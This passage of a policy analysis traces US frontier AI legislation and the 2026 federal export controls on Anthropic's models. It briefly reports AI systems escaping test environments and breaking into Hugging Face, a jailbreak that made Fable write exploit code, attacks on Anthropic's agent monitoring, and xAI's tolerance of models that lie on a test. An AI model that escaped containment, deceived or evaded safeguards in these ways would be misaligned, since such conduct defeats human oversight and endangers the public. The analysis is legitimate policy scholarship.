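In September Thune, by then majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, takes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have.

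Klobuchar wants any agreement to include a requirement that developers work with government experts who verify and test models. This would effectively turn the Senate bill into a licensing bill if companies had to wait for the testers to finish, however long they took.

The most drastic bill was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that same month. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill is not a step toward licensing, because a licensing system would let developers qualify to build the systems it covers. It has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

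In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it displaced state laws. Another plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes that government agencies sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and station independent examiners inside the companies.

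Two proposals came out on consecutive days in November, the first from California. Governor Newsom had ordered state agencies in September to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) identifies one of them as the "kill switch" from SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed. SB 1047 would have made developers build the switch. The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November would also let the state use it, by ordering an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

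They would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and allow a cap on AI systems that design their own successors. The standards would apply to "all AI developers", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the eventual bill keeps that wording, Chilson will have been right about California. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

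The second was an outline of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, one Republican and two Democrats. It combines safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

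| Date | Measure | Who proposed it | Heaviest instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive order on AI | President Biden | Reporting duty | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 2024 | SB 1047 (California) | Sen. Wiener | Binding standard | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| 2025 | RAISE bill as first passed (New York) | State legislators | Binding standard | Narrowed before taking effect |
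| September 2025 | SB 53 (California) | Sen. Wiener | Reporting duty | In force |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act as amended | Gov. Hochul and legislators | Registration | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois) | State legislators | Audit requirement | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Audit requirement | Discussion draft |
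| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Power to block | In House committee in September |
| July 2026 | "Kill switch" bill | Rep. Lieu | Power to block | Introduced |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Sens. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Power to block | In negotiation; no text in mid-September |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders and Rep. Casar | Outright ban | Introduced |
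| November 2026 | California recommendations | Gov. Newsom | Power to block | Bill promised for January |
| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Power to block | Outline |

Proposals have grown stricter much faster than laws. The strictest requirement in an enacted law is still the Illinois audit, and no state has tightened its own transparency law since passing it. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

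### What the federal drafters copied

Proposals became stricter after SB 53, but that doesn't show that SB 53 caused the change. The most concrete evidence that it contributed is Bullock's finding that parts of the Great American AI Act were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act also borrows from the states. Its framework duty uses California's phrasing and closely follows California's list of topics. Its audit clause uses Illinois's phrase "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". The sponsors also shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in the June draft, which was California's figure, to 72 hours, the figure in New York and Illinois.

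The drafters copied SB 53's four categories of critical safety incidents but left out the requirement that a theft of model weights or a loss of control must cause death or injury. That requirement was a compromise that had narrowed California's text.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" is better evidence for the objection. In SB 53, it determines what a developer must write about. The FRONTIER Act reuses most of that definition, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is present or impending. The Secretary could suspend a model after finding such a risk. The bill therefore uses a definition from a disclosure law as part of its test for suspending a model, which is an example of Volokh's cost mechanism.

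This borrowing probably didn't matter very much. SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill had their own definitions of mass harm, so drafters who wanted a trigger for emergency orders could have taken one from there. Copying made the FRONTIER Act's milder provisions easier to draft. But the parts that most worry accelerationists, the suspension orders and the licensed verifiers, have no counterpart in any of the three state laws, so the sponsors had to design these blocking powers themselves.

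### Trading state laws for a federal regulator

State laws can also lead to stricter federal bills through preemption, a route that none of Volokh's mechanisms quite describes. The AI industry and many Republicans want one national rule instead of many state ones. They need Democratic votes to get it through Congress, and Democrats can ask for a stronger federal law in return.

The Great American AI Act came out of a bargain like this. In 2025 Obernolte had supported a moratorium on state AI laws, which Bullock said would have replaced them with "essentially nothing". He then spent months looking for a Democrat who would back preemption. Rep. Lori Trahan agreed, and the resulting draft contained audits and a new regulator. When they turned it into the FRONTIER Act, they narrowed the preemption to the subjects of the federal rules. Trahan's office said this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer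 group that had objected to the June version. In their summary, the sponsors say the preemption clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

Under that bill, one side gives up the state transparency laws and gets, among other things, a federal power to suspend models. If the three states had not passed those laws, Republicans would have had less reason to accept the deal. This is a stronger argument for the objection than any its proponents published in 2025, although it depends on what opponents of state regulation chose to do.

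But it has two weaknesses. The moratorium campaign began before SB 53 became law and targeted state AI laws of every kind, so the pressure for a deal would have existed without SB 53. And the SAFE AI Act outline proposes emergency powers while leaving states free to go further, so its sponsors want those powers without restricting state laws in exchange.

### The timing test

If disclosure laws were driving demand for stricter ones, some of that demand should have appeared soon after SB 53. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have barred companies from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing program, but they did so on the day Newsom signed SB 53, so SB 53 didn't cause it. Over the next six months, the main change to a frontier law was in New York, which weakened its own.

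The direction of frontier AI bills changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the following weeks as unusually active, with the Illinois bill, a White House order and the House draft coming in quick succession. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that Mythos had led her to support the House draft.

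The power to block appeared between 4 June and 22 July, the date printed on the FRONTIER Act's text. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, one of the bill's sponsors cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". The administration's decision on 12 June to restrict Fable, another Anthropic model, under export-control law is a likelier influence, since the sponsors can hardly have devised the whole scheme of orders, hearings and appeals in response to an event of that same week. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which seems to be a response to the administration's improvised use of export-control law.

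Later proposals have a more plausible link to the summer's incidents. Lieu and his cosponsors pointed to the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act for the same reason (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Kuang links Newsom's order to alarm over rogue AI, and Beyer mentioned recent incidents when he released the SAFE AI outline.

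Politicians' stated reasons are weak evidence, because a legislator who has wanted a shutdown power for years will naturally cite a recent disaster to justify it. The lack of legislative activity over the winter is also only modest evidence against the objection, since a state legislator inspired by SB 53 in October 2025 could not have passed much before the following spring.

Some of the demand also came from disappointment with disclosure. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. This is close to Volokh's enforcement-need slope, in which people who find a mild rule useless come to prefer a harsh one. However, the groups blame voluntary commitments rather than SB 53, and cite the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts as reasons for urgency. They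 don't say whether SB 53's protections encouraged any of those whistleblowers to speak, but if so, the law contributed to the demand in a way that its opponents hadn't predicted.

The evidence suggests that Mythos and the events after it created most of the demand for stricter bills, while the state laws provided wording and something to bargain with. Bullock, who supports the state laws, writes that they were "always meant to lay the foundation for future efforts", so critics were right to expect pressure for more. But the critics have much less evidence that the pressure would have been weaker without the laws.

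### What would tell the explanations apart

| Observation | If disclosure laws drive stricter bills | If events drive them | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The months between SB 53 and Mythos | Proposals grow stricter | Little changes | New York weakened its law |
| Where the strict proposals appear | Mainly where a disclosure law exists | In many places at once | In California, and in Congress, which has no such law |
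| Size of the steps | One rung at a time | Several rungs at once | California's plan jumps from reporting to shutdown orders |
| What sponsors cite | Reports filed under the laws, or their failures | New capabilities and break-ins | Mostly capabilities and break-ins |
| A year without serious incidents | Bills keep getting stricter | Bills stall | Hasn't happened yet |

So far the table supports events as the explanation, but the second row is less decisive than it looks. Congress had no disclosure law of its own that could have led to a stricter bill, but its members could read three state laws. Comparing states won't settle much soon either, because only three have these laws, and legislators in at least two of them, California and New York, wanted something stricter from the start.

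Newsom may be the best single case, because he has had to decide how strictly to regulate AI three times. He vetoed a strict bill in 2024, signed a mild one, SB 53, in 2025 and proposed something stricter than the vetoed bill in 2026. After signing SB 53, he still supported the lighter approach before the incidents, and his office justified the new recommendations by what models had done and by the lack of federal oversight. This is evidence against the view that a year of administering a disclosure law got him used to regulating AI.

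California's first annual summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will allow a better test. If undecided legislators cite the summary when they vote for shutdown powers, the reporting requirement will have helped produce the stricter law. If they vote for those powers despite a reassuring summary, something else must have persuaded them.

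## Where did the federal controls on model releases in 2026 come from?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI held back one of its own at the government's request. These controls are the closest the United States has come to licensing frontier AI, although the administration had signed an order ruling out licensing ten days earlier. They came from a scare about hacking and an export law passed in 2018. State transparency laws don't seem to have played a part.

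### From Mythos to the June order

Fortune revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos model at the end of March, and Anthropic first described it publicly on 7 April, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Anthropic gave only a few partners access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Anthropic's announcement led the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures.

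By early May officials were considering a formal government review of new models. Some wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then compared the plan on television to the FDA's approval of drugs. The White House chief of staff reportedly played down Hassett's comments inside the administration, according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026).

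Officials drafted an executive order that was much milder than drug approval. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign the order on 21 May, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, had spoken to the president since the previous evening. Trump said he didn't want to do anything to endanger America's lead over China.

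Sacks reportedly passed on a fear that voluntary review "could harden into a de facto licensing regime" (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). According to Görgen, Sacks was still worried after the drafters added a clause forbidding mandatory licensing. These accounts rest on unnamed officials. If they are right, this slippery-slope argument is much clearer than any made in public against SB 53, because it specifies a first step, voluntary review, and an end, de facto licensing. But that review involved letting officials test models in private before release, which SB 53 doesn't require.

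Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order. The main change was a shorter review period, cut from 90 days to 30, as Lennett (2026) noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

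The administration gave up very little in Section 3(c) of the order, which provides that nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause limits only the review program. Section 5(a) preserves any authority that agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department kept all its powers over exports. The order also invoked no particular statute, and Just Security argued that without one the administration couldn't lawfully have created a permit system anyway.

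Few people were satisfied with the order. Senator Sanders complained that it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Thierer, who had testified against state AI laws the year before, thought open-ended orders like this one could give officials more ways to control AI, including what models may output.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos went to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

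The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The danger this posed is disputed. Sacks said that it enabled a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls.

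Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding over a narrow flaw. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Both sides had an interest in their version, but Anthropic's is more detailed, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

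Commerce's tool was an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular export. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this one relied on two powers:

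- under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- under the export regulations, it can require a license where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia

The second power is a poor fit because the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Germans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it was worried about.

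It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable only sends questions over the internet and gets answers back, and never receives the model's weights. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

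Commerce could reply that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because foreign companies can copy some of the model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggested, that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide.

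### How the controls ended

Commerce first relaxed the controls on 26 June, in a second letter that allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos. It dropped the license requirement for both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and computing power for official testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW.

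Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had pulled a model over safeguards that its own experts rated highly. Another official gave a reason that had little to do with Fable's flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes him telling Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

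OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and two days later the company released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July, after the administration had reportedly approved it.

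The White House denied that companies needed its permission to release models. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had started deciding which companies could use new models early, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

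### The framework nobody has published

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal what was in it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would see the details.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During a 30-day review before release, the model would stay in a high-security environment where only certain employees could use it and everyone who did would be logged. Officials from several agencies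 would take part, with no single office in charge.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown. Nobody outside the process can therefore check whether a later release follows the rules, or tell what would happen to a developer that declined a review.

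| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal authority | Binding on the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order setting up voluntary review | The president's general authority; no statute named | No |
| 12 June | License requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and export regulations | Yes |
| 26 June | Exemption for trusted users of Mythos 5 | The same export powers | Yes, for all other foreign users |
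| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | None; a request | Not formally |
| 30 June | End of the license requirement | The same export powers | No longer |
| August | Unpublished framework | The June order | Not formally |

### Was it de facto licensing?

People who disagree about most AI policy have called this a licensing system. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He conceded that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He also argued that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so government requests were no longer voluntary in practice.

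Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. He thought it was worse in some ways than an FDA for AI, which he also opposes. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds and within limits set by statute, and companies can challenge its decisions. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate privately over evidence it had mostly heard about by word of mouth.

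From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic was subject to an actual license requirement, which is stronger than de facto licensing. Foreigners could not lawfully use its models until an official agreed. This counts as licensing on the ladder from publication to license, even though the statute was about exports and the requirement applied to one company. OpenAI's case is closer to the usual meaning of de facto licensing. The company had a finished model and no legal duty to wait, but it delayed its full launch for 13 days until officials were satisfied.

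The White House's denial is legally correct, since no statute or order requires a developer to get permission for a release. But it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's own announcement that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

The evidence for a standing system is weaker. Conner, writing in August, relied on two cases from a single month and a framework he had not seen. The 30-day review amounts to de facto licensing if developers now treat it as compulsory, but not if some decline it without consequences. Even if Conner is right, the system would be narrower than most licensing proposals because it would exclude open models.

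### Was Sacks right that voluntary review would harden?

The events of June and July closely fit Sacks's prediction. By his account, the government made a request, Anthropic refused, and the government used force. Two weeks later, OpenAI received a request and agreed to it. By mid-July, officials were reportedly choosing who could use new models early, although the June order had described that choice as a collaboration with developers. These events supported anyone who had warned in May that "voluntary" cooperation wouldn't stay voluntary for long.

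But the review program that worried Sacks did not yet exist. The June order gave agencies sixty days to design it, and on 26 June OpenAI executives told reporters that there was still no framework, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Commerce acted against Anthropic using only powers that did not depend on the order.

A better version of the argument is that officials who are used to seeing models early might come to expect a say in whether they are released. Anthropic had been letting the government test its models before release for nearly two years, and CAISI had carried out about 40 such evaluations by May. The suspicion is reasonable, but Fable was stopped by a report from researchers at Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, rather than by the government's testing before the launch.

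OpenAI's reasons for cooperating are unclear too. It had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic, so it might have accepted a limited launch even without that order. But Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news", and OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two best models overnight. Fear of a similar order probably mattered, but nobody can say how much.

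Some pressure for mandatory testing arose independently of the voluntary program. Days before the canceled ceremony, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the right urged the president to require testing of advanced models.

Surprisingly, Sacks defended the export controls, presenting them as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. He had been worried about a procedure in May, but by June he was looking at what he took to be a cyberweapon. His change of emphasis is consistent with his prediction and illustrates Rizzo and Whitman's point that people can take a later step they once opposed because their situation has changed.

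### Did the lack of rules make the response harsher?

Five days after Trump canceled the signing, law professors Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein argued that its opponents had still left the government involved in AI, through what former White House adviser Dean Ball called an "opaque and essentially lawless" alternative, in which officials got access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case. They predicted that unless the government regulated carefully now, it would regulate in a panic when a serious threat arrived, with whatever a White House under pressure could "cook up in short order".

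Seventeen days later Commerce sent its letter. Their account explains the letter's details much better than Sacks's. A government with a law on dangerous models would not have needed a rule about foreign military intelligence to deal with a jailbreak. It might have targeted the flaw instead of foreigners, whose exclusion could have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the fix. It would probably also have had to give reasons. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation for what he called an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). Frazier himself later pointed to the government's failure to recruit technical experts and its neglect of CAISI (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

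However, this account omits that Trump signed the order only twelve days late, and that the government bypassed it ten days after he signed. It also omits that the framework was voluntary, so finishing it might not have helped. If Anthropic had declined to withdraw Fable under the framework, officials would still have needed another power to compel it, and export law would still have been available.

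The Pentagon had already been trying since earlier in the year to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar ones on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. Clear rules make favoritism easier to challenge in court, but they don't remove officials' motive for it.

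The secrecy is the hardest part to explain on this account. Haste can excuse an unexplained letter on a Friday evening, but by August officials had had two months to write settled rules, and they chose to keep them secret. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that month that outsiders would not learn the criteria for evaluating models or which companies were involved. So the lack of rules probably made the June controls cruder, but writing rules was not enough to make the process fair or open. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would do more to achieve that, and some of the bills in Congress include both.

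### Did public disclosure play any part?

Sacks was worried about officials getting private access to unreleased models. Frazier and Rozenshtein were worried about officials having strong powers and no procedure for using them. Whichever account is nearer the truth, neither is about a duty to publish. SB 53 gives officials no right to see a transparency report before the public does and no power to stop a release.

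Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April was the only disclosure that clearly mattered. Without it, the White House might not have started drafting an order when it did, and a critic could fairly conclude that disclosing a dangerous capability invites control. But Anthropic chose to make the announcement. It wanted its partners to use the model to find flaws in their own software, and it couldn't have asked them to do that without describing what the model could do. SB 53 may also have required a report on the model, but the big developers were already publishing such reports before the law existed.

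The state law had even less to do with the jailbreak in June. On the facts reported, the jailbreak had hurt nobody and involved no deception by the model, so Anthropic did not have to report it to California as a critical safety incident. The Amazon researchers' findings reached the federal government by another route. Neither power that Commerce cited has anything to do with state law, and the June order doesn't mention any state's AI law.

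Which governments restricted models also counts against the objection. The three states that had passed transparency laws had not restricted any, while the federal government, which no longer had a reporting duty of its own, restricted two and got a third delayed. This doesn't rule out indirect influence, since federal officials may have taken the risks more seriously because three legislatures had. But nobody has produced evidence of that, and Mythos gave them a much more obvious reason to worry.

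If anything, federal control grew while the public was getting less information. In early May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the details from its website within days. Soon after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The government's test of which models count as dangerous is classified, and its framework for reviewing them is secret.

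## Are transparency-only laws too weak if powerful AI is near?

Under SB 53, a company could find that its new model poses a serious catastrophic risk and release it the same day it publishes a summary of that finding. This would comply with the law if the company's own framework allowed the release. Many safety advocates object to transparency laws because they permit releases like this, whereas accelerationists worry that the laws could lead to licensing.

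Transparency-only laws look weaker to people who expect AI able to transform or endanger society within a few years. Disclosure helps mostly by building evidence for later decisions, and if they are right, there won't be time for many such decisions. Some of them work on the technology. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

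### What SB 53 leaves out

Americans for Responsible Innovation has made the most complete case that SB 53 is too weak. It objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also objects that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could write in its safety framework that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and it can withdraw a promise by publishing a new version. No agency has emergency powers, and a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty to reduce it.

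The last point is slightly overstated, because a company that promised in its framework to reduce such a risk would have to do so.

The group also complains that SB 53 can't adapt, but this is an argument against copying the law into a federal statute, which Congress might take years to amend. The group expects California's legislature, which passes hundreds of bills a year, could update its own law.

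Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* gives SB 53 an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles of AI oversight. The lowest score, a 1, is for data stewardship, because SB 53 doesn't make developers explain where their training data came from. That score is a little unfair, because a separate California law, AB 2013, already requires summaries of training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines that law in detail. Without the data stewardship score, the average would be 2. The article's main criticism, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that companies have to describe what they do but don't have to prove that it works. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so people injured by a model can't.

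These critics want different measures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, regrets that California doesn't require audits. Some advocates would require an independent audit of each model before release and let a regulator refuse any model that failed, which would be a license. Others, including Senator Sanders and the campaign group PauseAI, want to pause the development of advanced AI. In September 2026, Senator Wiener joined a call to slow development at the leading companies, but he did not ask for a pause. Later that month, Sam Altman asked for government help coordinating a slowdown treaty with China.

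### From a published document to a safer model

Disclosure makes a model safer only if several things happen in order. The developer has to disclose something true and relevant, and someone who understands it has to read it. That reader, or someone the reader can persuade, needs the power and the will to act. Finally, the developer has to change course before the harm happens.

In the usual theory, as Stanford Law School summarizes it, transparency laws work through outside pressure. Customers and investors leave companies that behave badly, shareholders demand reform, and executives protect their reputations. This works less well for catastrophic risk than for food labels. Shoppers can protect themselves by not buying a food, but customers who cancel a subscription to a dangerous model are still exposed to the harm it causes.

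Shen and colleagues describe three ways that laws requiring disclosures about training data can fail, and the same failures can affect safety disclosures. Sometimes the law asks for information that doesn't serve its purpose. Sometimes nobody can check the information. For example, an outsider can't find out by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data, so workers or suppliers who know the truth may have to prompt an investigation. And sometimes the information is accurate but changes nothing. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research finding that most people neither understand nor use the disclosures that laws require.

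That last finding matters less for frontier AI, where a few dozen expert readers might be enough. Some such readers have already made models safer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards.

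In these cases the outsiders were experts, had access to systems the public never sees and dealt with companies that wanted to fix the flaws. SB 53 guarantees none of this. It does give the Office of Emergency Services an official role in reading what developers report, and at least one person with relevant expertise, Michael Chen, has joined the office since working on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford. But the office can't order a developer to change anything.

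### What companies promised and what they did

SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks, so its effect depends heavily on what they put in them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, tracks these documents. Gallagher's article for the group, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the first draft from xAI, the maker of the Grok models, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version of August 2025 had one clear rule, that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

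All this happened before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The same conduct now could give the attorney general a case against xAI, which is the best reply to the claim that the law does nothing. But xAI could avoid the case by deleting the rule and publishing a reason.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its detailed voluntary policy. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than that policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its voluntary promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions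 as a result. He was describing commercial pressure, but fining companies for breaking their own commitments gives them another reason to commit to less.

The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law that same month. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for hacking ability, and the watchdog read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure the kind of independence on which this exception depends.

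In May, OpenAI published a second document for legal compliance, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for hacking, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company said it would place each new model in a tier from one to three in every category. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that it published no tiers for its next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI instead assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover loss of control. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied.

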